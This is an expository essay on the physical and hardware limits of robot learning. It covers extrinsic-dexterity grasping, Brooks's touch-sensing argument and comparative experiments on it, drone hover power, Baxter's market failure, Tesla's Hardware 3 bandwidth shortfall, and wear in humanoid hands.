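In *Learning Extrinsic Dexterity with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives* (2023), Yang, Magnusson and colleagues tested Zhou and Held's method on their own Panda. The method picked up boxes in 70% of trials when the boxes started beside a wall, but in only 32% when they started near the middle of the workspace. Their own system succeeded in 96% of trials beside a wall and 98% near the middle. It uses a depth image taken from above to choose where to push, flip or grasp, so it does not need to track the box or receive a target grasp.

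The robot learned only the flip, while its pushing and grasping were written by hand. With a hand-written flip in place of the learned one, it still succeeded in 92% of trials that started beside a wall and 88% of those that started in the middle. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from being able to push the box to a wall and try again. The robot still depended on walls, and one was always nearby because it worked inside a walled area 44.8 cm square.

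A wall can also rise so far above the tilted box that it blocks the gripper. In simulations by Kobashi and Tomizuka (2025), reported in *Leveraging Extrinsic Dexterity for Occluded Grasping on Grasp Constraining Walls*, Zhou and Held's method succeeded every time with a low wall, where tilting the box counted as success, and never with a tall one. Kobashi and Tomizuka's own policy stands the box up, then pushes it along the wall to where the gripper can reach it. It succeeded every time with both walls in that comparison, and in 90% to 100% of simulated trials with other objects and walls of different lengths. With six real objects, it succeeded in 90% of trials overall.

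The real-world test was easier in some ways. A tall wall would have blocked the camera's view, so the researchers used a short one, arguing that the contact happens near the bottom. They also located the objects with printed markers and gave the policy the length of the wall. They left bins with tall walls, which may have no open end to push the box towards, for later work.

*Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) describes a policy for more varied surroundings, trained in many computer-generated scenes so that a robot could move objects onto steps and inside places such as cabinets, where it must avoid the walls and ceiling. The policy worked in real surroundings it had not trained in.

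Zhong and Lee (2026), in *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field*, removed the need for markers, tracking and a target position. Their policy estimates from depth images how close an object is to being graspable and moves it until the estimate is good enough. They placed ten real objects in awkward positions, where an immediate grasp worked 8% of the time. With the policy, the robot picked them up in 31 of 50 trials. The robot nearly always succeeded once the object was in a good position, but some objects slid away while being moved, and it consistently failed with a soft, slippery snack packet.

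A table edge can serve the same purpose as a wall, because a box that sticks out over the edge has its underside exposed. *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both walls and edges, but with a five-fingered hand. *FlatLab* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two-finger grippers on 104 simulated flat objects. Always sliding the object to the edge succeeded in at most 32% of attempts, and always lifting it with two arms in at most 41%, because large boxes, thin discs and towels need different methods. A system that could choose to slide the object, lift it with two arms or squeeze cloth into a fold succeeded in 81% of attempts on its training objects and 69% on new kinds of object.

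General-purpose policies had more trouble with new objects. One such policy, π0.5, is a *vision-language-action model*, a pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot motions. In the same tests, it fell from 69% on training objects to 25% on new kinds of objects. *PhyDEX* (2026) is a benchmark that tests such models on extrinsic dexterity involving fast motion.

In *Uni-PNP*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up objects without using walls or edges. The fingers tip the object against the table as they close, much as a person picks up a phone lying flat. They tested the policy in simulation on objects for which a grasp-planning program had found no collision-free grasp. It brought 76% of them to a target position with the kinds of gripper it had trained on, and 67% with the Panda's gripper, which it had not trained on. The policy also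 received each object's weight and friction, which a real robot would have to estimate. Many of these objects may have been too low to grip rather than too wide, so the result does not show that a Panda could lift Zhou and Held's box from an open table.

It does show that a robot may score 0% for reasons other than its hardware. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the policy on the difficult objects from the start, its success rate stayed near zero for all 15,000 rounds of training. When they spent the first 5,000 rounds on smaller, easily grasped objects and the other 10,000 on the difficult ones, the policy succeeded about three times in four with the same grippers and table.

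## Robot hands and the dispute over touch

A robot hand with jointed fingers can turn a hammer round in its grip if its policy is good enough, whereas a two-finger gripper needs help from gravity, a table or a wall. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (separate directions of movement), has been on sale since 2005. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) attributes the hand's slow adoption to the difficulty of controlling it.

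In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks gave another reason why robot hands remain clumsy. He argued that people rely on a rich sense of touch, while today's humanoid robots learn mostly from images and recorded motion. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He also has long experience of it, because his previous company sold factories thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body.

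### Brooks's argument

Brooks begins with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In his account, each relied on engineers first putting the data into a form that kept what matters to people, although people often say that large networks learned these tasks from raw data. Speech systems use processing that telephone engineers developed when they worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks check every part of a picture for the same patterns, an idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already split into common pieces of words. Touch has no similar tradition of preparing data, because nobody has had a reason to record a touch, send it somewhere and play it back.

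He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long.

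Humanoid companies record almost none of this information. Figure had announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people at work, and Tesla was having workers wear cameras while they folded shirts. Brooks concluded that these companies were collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are training robots to do the wrong thing, because a policy maps current sensor readings to an immediate action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. This second objection is weaker, because many policies already do more than react. ALOHA's policy predicts two seconds of movement at a time, and others have a memory.

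In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he was confident on both points for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a further argument, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he left his forecast for dexterous hands unchanged.

### Missing sensors and missing data

The essay combines two claims that need different evidence. The sensor claim is that a hand without touch sensors can't be dexterous, whatever policy controls it. This is a component claim, an upper bound on C(B, E) for such hands. The data claim is that a robot won't learn dexterity from video and recorded motion, even if sensors cover its fingers. It is about how people search for a policy and doesn't address how good the best policy would be.

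Brooks explained his claims further in replies to readers. When one reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors, he answered that he was only arguing against relying on ordinary colour cameras. He told another that measuring forces at the motors would not be enough, because some of the sensing has to be in the skin. A third mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that humanoid companies are promising everything human hands can do, at human speed. Yet he told another reader that he was not arguing about speed, and that robots trained by current methods would not learn the tasks at all. A slow but reliable robot trained by those methods would disprove that last claim, but it would still fall short of the human speed that companies promise.

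*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) supports the sensor claim with Newton's second law, F = ma. A camera shows how things move, so a robot that relies on it has to infer the forces. This is especially hard when nothing moves. Suppose two fingers hold a 60 g egg from opposite sides, each pressing with force N. The two pushes cancel, so the egg stays still whether the fingers press gently or hard. If μ is the coefficient of friction and W the egg's weight, the egg won't slip as long as

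2μN ≥ W

If the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5 and the egg's weight W is about 0.6 newtons, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons. Until the shell cracks, the egg looks the same in an image whether each finger presses with 0.6 newtons or 6.

A robot without touch sensors can still detect contact indirectly. If a finger stops short of the angle it was told to reach, something is in the way, and a motor draws more current when it pushes harder. ALOHA's policies received only camera images and joint angles, yet they could fit a battery into a remote control.

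*Tactile Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, argues that robots will need touch for human-like dexterity because people need it. The match video is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a comment on Brooks's essay, signed Oliver, a robot-hand researcher pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life and needed only about 20 extra seconds to find a method without it. He expected her to become about as fast with practice. His own group had built soft hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensing, because the material yields to fit the object. He still agreed with Brooks's view of humanoids, and agreed that dexterity will ultimately need sensing.

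The woman with numbed fingertips did light the match, so the task does not require fingertip sensation. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is more than most robots can do.

### Strength and gearing

Even perfect touch sensors would not help a finger that is too weak or breaks too soon. Brooks notes that one German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 kinds of two-finger gripper, while nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and working life that industry needs. His claim is about what has been built so far, but there is a mechanical reason behind it. A motor small enough to fit in a finger or palm needs a lot of gearing to press hard.

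Gearing also makes contact harder to detect at the motor. It multiplies the motor's friction at the joint by the gear ratio, just as it multiplies the motor's torque. If a motor has 0.001 newton-metres of friction and 200:1 gearing (illustrative figures), the joint resists with 0.2 newton-metres. At a fingertip 8 cm away, that friction can mask a contact force below about 2.5 newtons, which is four times the force needed to hold the egg. This is a good reason to put sensors in the skin, as Brooks recommends, though it applies less to hands with low gearing.

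### OpenAI's block and Rubik's cube

The best-known results without touch sensing came from OpenAI. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues there trained a Shadow hand to turn a block on its palm to a series of requested orientations. The hand came with touch sensors, but the researchers chose not to use them because the policy would learn entirely in simulation and they could not simulate the sensors well. Each fingertip sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also changed with the temperature, the weather and the shape of the contact.

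They used reinforcement learning with the reward

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

where dₜ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target at step t. The policy earned 5 extra points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Domain randomisation varied the masses by up to 50%, the friction by up to 30% and the block's size by up to 5%. With 384 computers generating experience, the policy got about two years of simulated practice every hour. It learned several human grips without seeing any demonstrations. For precise grips it favoured the little finger, which on this hand can move in one more direction than the index finger.

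The physical hand typically reached about a dozen targets in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. Touch sensing was therefore not necessary for turning a block, but OpenAI had replaced it with a cage of 16 tracking cameras to locate the fingertips and three ordinary cameras to track the block.

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used the same model of hand on a much harder object. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves, which it did by turning the top face and flipping the cube over to bring another face to the top.

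The main advance was *automatic domain randomisation*, which removes the need to choose the ranges by hand. Each property of the simulation, such as friction, starts at a single value, and its range widens as the policy improves, as in Zhou and Held's later work. From time to time, the algorithm sets one property to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's average performance p there. For the upper edge H, the rule is

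H ← H + Δ if p is above a high threshold

H ← H − Δ if p is below a low threshold

and the lower edge follows the mirror image of this rule. Eventually the simulation is so varied that no fixed way of moving works everywhere. A network with memory does better if it uses its first few movements to find out how this particular hand and cube behave. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that theirs did, much as the A1 robot learned to estimate the ground under its feet.

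OpenAI reported that the hand solved 60% of scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, but 20% of the hardest ones, which took 26. If every rotation is equally likely to fail, a 20% success rate over 26 rotations means that each one succeeds about 94% of the time. In some experiments, the policy used readings from sensors in the cube that measured how far each face had turned.

The hand also needed a lot of maintenance. The engineers enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which made its tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. They also set each motor's maximum torque as low as they could without losing reliable movement, partly to stop the hand breaking, so the policy couldn't use the hand's full strength.

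Later teams needed less equipment. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a hand that turned a cube in an open laboratory, with no cage. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that used a single ordinary depth camera to turn objects it had not trained on. A typical turn took about seven seconds, even when the hand faced downwards and had to keep the object from falling.

### The same hand with and without touch

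Robot hands have also become much cheaper. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released the LEAP Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motors and costs about $2,000. It is still hard to control. In *DexMani*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) rotated objects with it at an average success rate of 57.5%, higher than with the other methods they tried.

The most careful comparison on a real robot comes from *When Does Touch Matter?* (Jiang, Dominguez and Seita, 2026), in which a LEAP Hand had to take a particular object out of clutter. Every policy learned from the same 320 demonstrations and ran 25 times, five in each of five scenes. With cameras and joint readings alone, the robot succeeded in 14 trials. It succeeded in 15 when the policy also received forces estimated from the motor currents, in 18 when it instead received readings from 508 tiny force sensors on the fingertips,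 and in 24 when it received both. The gains from adding either signal alone could easily be luck, but if touch and force information made no difference, a gap as large as that between 14 and 24 would arise by chance about one time in 500.

Touch hardly mattered in the easier scenes. With a large ball among clutter, the robot succeeded five times out of five using all its sensors and four times using cameras alone. With a small ball in the open, it succeeded four times either way. But when the target was a small round object packed against the rim of a crowded box, it succeeded five times out of five with all its sensors and only once with cameras alone. Without touch, the robot often detected a poor grip only after lifting its hand and leaving the object behind, while with touch it usually detected the problem before lifting and tried again.

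The result fits Brooks's view that sensing at the motors is not enough. It also shows that the benefit of good sensors depends on how a policy processes their readings. Four other policies received the same readings but processed them differently, and they succeeded in 15 to 21 trials, the worst doing hardly better than cameras alone. Even the camera-only robot had some force sensing, because its low-level controller used the motor currents to make the hand yield on contact. The LEAP Hand's thick fingertips also had trouble getting into narrow gaps, which no policy could fix.

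Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RealDexUMI*, compared policies on a wider range of tasks. Their hand has five fingers, six motors and touch sensors in its fingertips. They trained each policy on 200 demonstrations and ran it 20 times:

| Task | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up several objects | 100% | 100% |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 100% | 90% |
| Twisting a cap | 100% | 80% |
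| Two-handed task | 90% | 60% |
| Inserting a plug | 85% | 45% |
| Putting something away in a drawer | 85% | 70% |
| Picking up tea with tweezers | 80% | 55% |
| Egg task | 70% | 60% |
| **Average** | **88.75%** | **70%** |

Touch helped most with the plug, where the hand blocks the view and an error of a millimetre matters. The policy's only camera was in the hand, so a second viewpoint might have recovered some of the performance lost without touch. The motors drive the fingers through worm gears, which a push on the finger usually can't turn backwards, so the motor currents would have carried little information about contact. The hand probably depended on its fingertip sensors more than a hand with easily reversed gears would.

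Other teams have found larger effects. In *Dex-X* (2026), a real robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 trials with vision and touch, 14 without vision, 11 without touch and 8 with neither. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), a robot controlled by OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra inserted a tube into a hole 99% of the time with touch and 31% without. When the tube got stuck, the robot tried new angles if it had touch, but otherwise kept repeating nearly the same attempt. Glass is also hard for cameras, and in *TransDex* (2026) a policy without touch started to rotate a glass cup before its fingers had reached it.

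The scores without touch are only lower bounds, and teleoperation suggests that better policies could raise them. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks for simulated Shadow hands, including stapling paper and inserting a plug. People controlled the hands by moving their own in front of a virtual-reality headset, without feeling contact, and recorded successful demonstrations of every task. The best of six learned policies succeeded only 24.4% of the time. Cheng and colleagues kept only the successful demonstrations, so the operators' success rate is unknown. But if people can do these tasks by sight, even slowly, the tasks are possible without touch sensors.

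In the same benchmark, touch did raise the average success rate of one policy, KineDex, in five of the six groups of tasks. With 123 simulated touch sensors on each hand, KineDex succeeded about 20% of the time on average over all tasks, and less than 5% of the time on tasks that required fitting parts together.

### Learning from recorded touch

Researchers can test the two claims separately by training a robot with touch and then running it on vision alone. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes policies trained this way, one of which inserted a tube in 92% of simulated trials. This is evidence against the sensor claim for that task, but it does not support the approach of companies that train on video alone, because the training data included touch. The policy's success rate fell to 58% when the researchers changed the camera.

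The best support for the data claim comes from *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The researchers kept the robot's sensors and its 150 demonstrations per task the same, but added recordings of people doing the tasks, including what their hands felt. Average success at turning a page, screwing in a light bulb and flipping a switch rose from 0% with no human recordings to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. More recordings might have helped even without touch data, so this doesn't prove that touch was crucial. In another test, the researchers stopped training the policy to predict touch, and its average success over five tasks fell from 70% to 42%, even though it still received the touch readings.

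When Xu and colleagues trained the policy on the positions the fingers had reached, instead of the commands the operator had given, its average fell from 88.75% to 51.25%, twice the loss from removing touch. As with ALOHA, the commands contain information about force that the positions lack. Video of human hands records positions but not commands, so this result supports Brooks's doubts about video. It also suggests that a person who demonstrates the task through the robot's own hand can provide part of the missing force information without touch sensors.

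Researchers have also started to build the recording technology that Brooks found lacking. In *OSMO* (2025), a person wipes a whiteboard while wearing a glove with touch sensors, and the robot then wears the same kind of glove. The robot scored 72% on average over 12 attempts. Policies without touch did worse, often because they pressed too lightly or lost hold of the sponge. Brooks praised a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand alongside the operator's own. He first wrote that it reproduced touch on the operator's fingertips, but after asking Agrawal, he corrected this to say that the operator feels only the forces at the joints.

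### Results that would settle the dispute

Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed household challenges for humanoids, including one in which the robot has to hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. If a robot with cameras but no force or touch sensing buttoned unfamiliar shirts as quickly and reliably as a person, it would refute the sensor claim for a task where fingers block the cameras' view and cloth deforms. If the robot had also trained only on video and recorded motion, it would refute the data claim too. A video of one success would not be enough, because showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. Most of the real-robot comparisons above ran 30 trials or fewer per task.

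The sensor claim would gain strong support if skilled operators, after long practice, could not button the shirt using only the robot's cameras but could once they felt the forces on its fingers. Another failure by a robot without touch would be weaker evidence. The data claim could be tested by adding equal numbers of recordings with and without touch. Brooks would have a strong case if success kept rising with the touch recordings but levelled off with the others.

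Finding a coin in a pocket is the hardest case for cameras. Brooks gives the similar example of reaching into an inside pocket of his bag, recognising the objects by feel and pulling out the one he wants. A camera outside the pocket provides almost no information about where the coin is, so by Majumdar and colleagues' bound, a policy that relies on it can do little better than a blind one. It is still unclear whether the robot needs sensors in its skin or could manage with readings from its motors and joints. Even with touch sensors, robots are a long way from finding a coin in a pocket. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) tested a robot hand that had to grasp objects by touch, without seeing them. The hand succeeded with 60% of familiar objects and 43% of new ones in the researchers' main comparison, but failed in 73 of 100 real-world attempts.

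## Limits that held: energy, durability and onboard computing

Learning has overcome or weakened most of the limits described so far, but some have held. The clearest example is the energy a drone needs to hover, which has a physical minimum that no policy can change.

### The power needed to hover

A drone hovers by pushing air downwards. If air passes through the rotors at speed v, the rotors move ρAv kilograms of it each second, where ρ is the air's density and A is the total area the rotors sweep. With ideal rotors, the air keeps speeding up until it reaches 2v some way below. The thrust T is the mass of air moved per second times this final speed, so T = 2ρAv². The power is the thrust times the speed of the air at the rotors:

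P = Tv = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A 1 kg drone needs 9.81 newtons of thrust to hover. If it has four rotors with a radius of 12.7 cm, the formula gives about 44 W at sea level, so a 50 Wh battery lasts at most 69 minutes. Real motors and propellers waste some of the energy, and at 60% efficiency the drone stays up for about 41 minutes. A smoother policy might add a few minutes to that, but no policy could keep the drone up for more than 69.

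A bigger battery helps less than one might expect, because the drone has to carry it. Power grows with weight to the power 1.5, so flight time is proportional to

m_b / (m₀ + m_b)^1.5

where m_b is the battery's mass and m₀ is the mass of everything else. This is largest when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone. Suppose the 50 Wh battery weighs 250 g. Replacing it with one of 1.5 kg, the best size for this drone, gives six times the energy but raises the ideal flight time only from 69 minutes to about two hours. Even that is optimistic, since the heavier drone would need stronger motors and a stronger frame.

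The formula assumes that the drone hovers in one place, in still air and well above the ground. Flying forward at a moderate speed takes less power than hovering, because the rotors meet more air each second. So if the task is only to stay airborne near some spot, a policy can save energy by flying in circles without violating the bound, which applies only to hovering.

### Soaring and perching

A glider sinks slowly through the air around it, so it climbs whenever that air rises faster than the glider sinks. A 1 kg glider that sinks at 0.6 m/s (an illustrative figure) loses about 6 joules of potential energy per second. That is less than a seventh of what the hovering drone needs, and rising air can supply all of it.

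Sunlit ground produces columns of warm rising air called *thermals*. They are invisible and drift and break up within minutes, so a glider has to work out from its own motion where the lift is strongest. In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field* (2018), Reddy and colleagues taught a real glider with a two-metre wingspan to do this. Its policy adjusted the bank angle at intervals to gain as much height as possible. The researchers found the policy using only experience pooled from several days of flights.

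The policy relied on two cues that the glider could estimate with onboard instruments alone. One was whether the upward wind was getting stronger or weaker. The other was the force rolling the glider to one side, which shows where the lift is because stronger lift under one wing pushes that wing up.

A year earlier, in *Empirical evaluation of a Q-Learning Algorithm for Model-free Autonomous Soaring*, Lecarpentier, Rapp and colleagues (2017) had used Q-learning to let a glider keep learning during the flight. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each possible action in each situation and updates the estimates after every step. The glider stayed up longer by using updraughts that changed over time, with no prior model of where they would be.

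Aircraft can also soar by planning instead of learning. *Autonomous Thermalling as a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process (Extended Version)* (2018) has the aircraft plan how to gather information about the thermal. Such a planner may accept a less favourable turn now because it will reveal where the lift is.

The best body for soaring also depends on the policy. *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimised a simulated glider's shape and policy together. The glider had to reach as many waypoints as it could in a limited time, and it learned to explore the surrounding air, avoid sinking regions and trade spare height for speed. It earned a higher reward than a glider optimised only to lose as little energy as possible while gliding, although the second glider was better by the usual measure on a specification sheet.

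Wind also rises when it blows against a hillside, and *Breaking the Circle* (2025) presents a way to control small drones that soar on it. If such a drone flies into a wind as fast as its own airspeed, it stays above one point on the ground, like a hovering drone, but uses little or no motor power. The 44 W figure assumed still air, so it still holds. Soaring this way requires a suitable hill and a steady wind, neither of which exists inside a building.

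Where there is something to land on, such as a ledge, a drone watching a place can save energy by perching with its rotors off. A camera and computer that draw 4 W together could run for over 12 hours on the same 50 Wh battery. Landing is the hard part, especially for fixed-wing aircraft, which have to pitch up sharply to lose speed just before they touch down. In *Learning to Perform a Perched Landing on the Ground Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Waldock and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning to plan this manoeuvre and flew the resulting trajectories on a real aircraft.

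### Baxter, the cheap factory robot

Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, launched a two-armed factory robot called Baxter in 2012. It cost $22,000, while a conventional industrial robot cost several times as much with installation and programming. Springs in its joints made Baxter safe to work beside but imprecise, with arms accurate to only about 5 mm. Each arm could carry about 2.2 kg.

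Rethink expected software to make up for this. A worker could teach Baxter a job by moving its arms, and the robot used cameras in its wrists to find objects. A later update let it use printed markers to detect when someone had moved it or its workbench. Manufacturers expressed the opposing view, that factory work needs precise arms, mostly through what they bought.

Rethink sold thousands of robots to factories, but not enough to sustain the company. It closed in October 2018 after a sale to another firm fell through. By then, its Danish competitor Universal Robots had sold more than 20,000 arms. Those arms were also safe enough to work near people. They cost more than Baxter, but they could return to a position within about 0.1 mm.

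Baxter's hardware was probably not good enough for many jobs with the software of the time. But ALOHA later did precise work with arms no more accurate than Baxter's, using methods that did not exist in 2012. Baxter could also learn. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2016), Pinto and Gupta had a Baxter practise 50,000 grasps over 700 hours, after which it picked up objects it had not seen before about two times in three. This was a notable research result, but the grasping was far too unreliable for a production line.

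Precision cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2015 Rethink released Sawyer, a one-armed robot with a repeatability of 0.1 mm and a price of $29,000, and the company still failed. Sawyer may have come too late, after customers had settled on a competitor, or Rethink may have spent too much before it sold enough robots, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The claim that nobody could make a factory robot useful enough at Baxter's price held up against the software available between 2012 and 2018. It is established only for that software, because nobody has repeated the commercial test with a modern policy on the same arms.

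Brooks has since argued that robots will not get cheaper the way computers did. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising his essays, quotes his estimate that robots able to lift what people lift might be four times as large as they need to be. Shrinking them would then cut the price at most fourfold. Small robot arms have already fallen in price by more than that since ALOHA, but they carry less than a kilogram. Brooks's estimate concerns robots that do heavy work, where metal and motors make up more of the cost.

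### Tesla's driving computers

Tesla made the opposite mistake to most people in the earlier cases. Starting in October 2016, it repeatedly announced that its cars had all the hardware they needed and lacked only the software. It later replaced the computers in those cars for owners who had bought its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD).

Tesla introduced the replacement, *Hardware 3*, in 2019. According to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), the company said it had the hardware for full self-driving, and some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 extra for the software. Tesla was claiming that the capability C(B, E) was high enough for driving without supervision. One car that drove safely without supervision would have been evidence for this, but Tesla had no such car when it made the claim.

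In 2024, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk proposed a free upgrade to the next computer, Hardware 4, but Tesla Oracle's *Tesla HW3 vehicles can’t achieve Unsupervised FSD* (2026) found no real progress on it a year and a half later. On an earnings call on 22 April 2026, Musk conceded that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", although Tesla had once thought it did, according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). About four million cars are affected, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) dates from early 2019 to early 2023.

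Musk's reason was *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. He said Hardware 3 had an eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth. Bandwidth matters because a large network's weights don't fit on the processor, so the chip has to fetch them from memory each time it runs the network. If the weights take up M gigabytes and the bandwidth is b gigabytes per second, the chip can run the network at most b/M times a second, however fast it does arithmetic.

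The limit is tighter for an *autoregressive transformer*, the type of network Musk mentioned. It produces its output one piece at a time, as a language model produces text, and each piece requires another run of the network. Suppose the weights take up 1 GB and each driving decision takes ten runs. These figures are only illustrative, because Tesla has not published the real ones. At Hardware 4's published bandwidth of 224 GB per second, the car makes about 22 decisions a second. At an eighth of that bandwidth, it makes fewer than three, and at 30 m/s it travels almost 11 m between decisions.

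At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new explanation for the low bandwidth. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that he blamed a part of the chip designed by another company and said it looked like a hardware bug. Tesla had intended Hardware 3 to have about a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth, and in 2019 it published a figure of 68 GB per second per chip. In April, Musk had said the ratio was an eighth, which is only 28 GB per second given Hardware 4's 224. At the meeting he did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault, but the company probably knew about it by April.

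Tesla had earlier attributed the problem to self-driving needing more computing power than the company expected. Both explanations may be true, in which case even someone who knew exactly how much bandwidth the task needed would have overestimated the car's capability, because the published specification was wrong.

Hardware 3's limit is a component claim, that unsupervised driving needs a more capable computer. The maximum in C(B, E) must exclude policies that the onboard computer can't run in time, but a smaller network may be able to do the same job as a larger one, as it did on the forest drone. Tesla tried something similar with *distillation*, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in April that a distilled version of the newer software would come to Hardware 3, but only for supervised driving.

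Nobody has proved that an adequate network could not fit on the computer, but the evidence is much stronger than an ordinary track record. Tesla had seven years, millions of cars and a large financial reason to succeed, and admitting failure exposed it to expensive claims. Musk also said the cameras would need replacing, so the admission was not only about the computer.

The owners' position was still unclear in December 2026. Musk had suggested in April that small factories in large cities could refit the cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla passed over a question about free upgrades that shareholders had ranked fifth. At the December meeting, Musk agreed that owners should be able to transfer their software to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amount or date. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026)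 reports that the company may face lawsuits.

Buying a newer car would not yet give these owners what they paid for. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began to release on 21 November, still requires the driver to watch the road (快科技). Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones where its robotaxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by December (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). The robotaxis are some evidence that the newer hardware is sufficient in mapped-out areas, but not that it is sufficient everywhere a customer might drive.

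### Heat and wear in humanoid robots

A robot that performs a task once may still be unable to do it all day, partly because its motors heat up. A motor holding a heavy box in place does no mechanical work, but current still flows through its windings, and all the electrical power becomes heat. Resistive heating grows with the square of torque, so a motor that can hold a given torque indefinitely can hold twice that torque only about a quarter of the time. This is a physical limit for a given motor and cooling system.

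A policy can delay overheating by using less torque, whether the robot is running or holding a box. Holding the box half as far from the shoulder halves the torque its weight exerts there and cuts the resulting heating to a quarter.

Hands are especially hard to cool and maintain because so many parts have to fit into a small space. In November 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure in its Figure 02 humanoids, which had spent about 11 months loading sheet metal at a BMW plant. Figure attributed this to tight packaging, heat and moving cables, and redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. The robots had handled more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation. This was a long deployment for humanoids, but 1,250 hours is only 52 days of continuous work.

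Tesla has had similar trouble with its humanoid, Optimus. In mid-2025 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported overheating joint motors, weak hands and transmission parts that wore out early. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk told investors more than a year later that Tesla still had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. A Tesla engineer on the same call said that the hand was one of the hardest parts and that the custom gears were not yet reliable. Musk added that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant rubbing, and that, unlike skin, they can't heal.

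A month is a demanding target for a finger. If it closes once every five seconds around the clock, it closes more than 500,000 times in 30 days and over six million times in a year. Engineers often estimate the wear on a sliding surface with Archard's law:

V = K F s / H

Here V is the volume of material that rubs off, F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the distance they slide, H is the hardness of the softer surface and K is a constant for the pair of materials. Soft fingertips have a low H, so they wear faster, which is the conflict Musk described. But F and s depend partly on the policy. A robot that grips half as hard and lets objects slip half as far wears its fingertips a quarter as fast. To grip gently without dropping things, it has to measure how hard it is pressing, so better touch sensing might make hands more durable as well as more dexterous.

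Continuous work needs tougher hands than anyone has yet put on a humanoid. That claim has held for only a few years, and because it is about components, better parts may well refute it, as they did on a smaller scale when OpenAI's engineers made their robot hand's tendons last several times longer. Brooks expects slow progress. His rule, according to Wladawsky-Berger, is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. This is a rule of thumb from his career, but it is a useful warning that a successful demonstration is little evidence of how well a robot will work in daily use.

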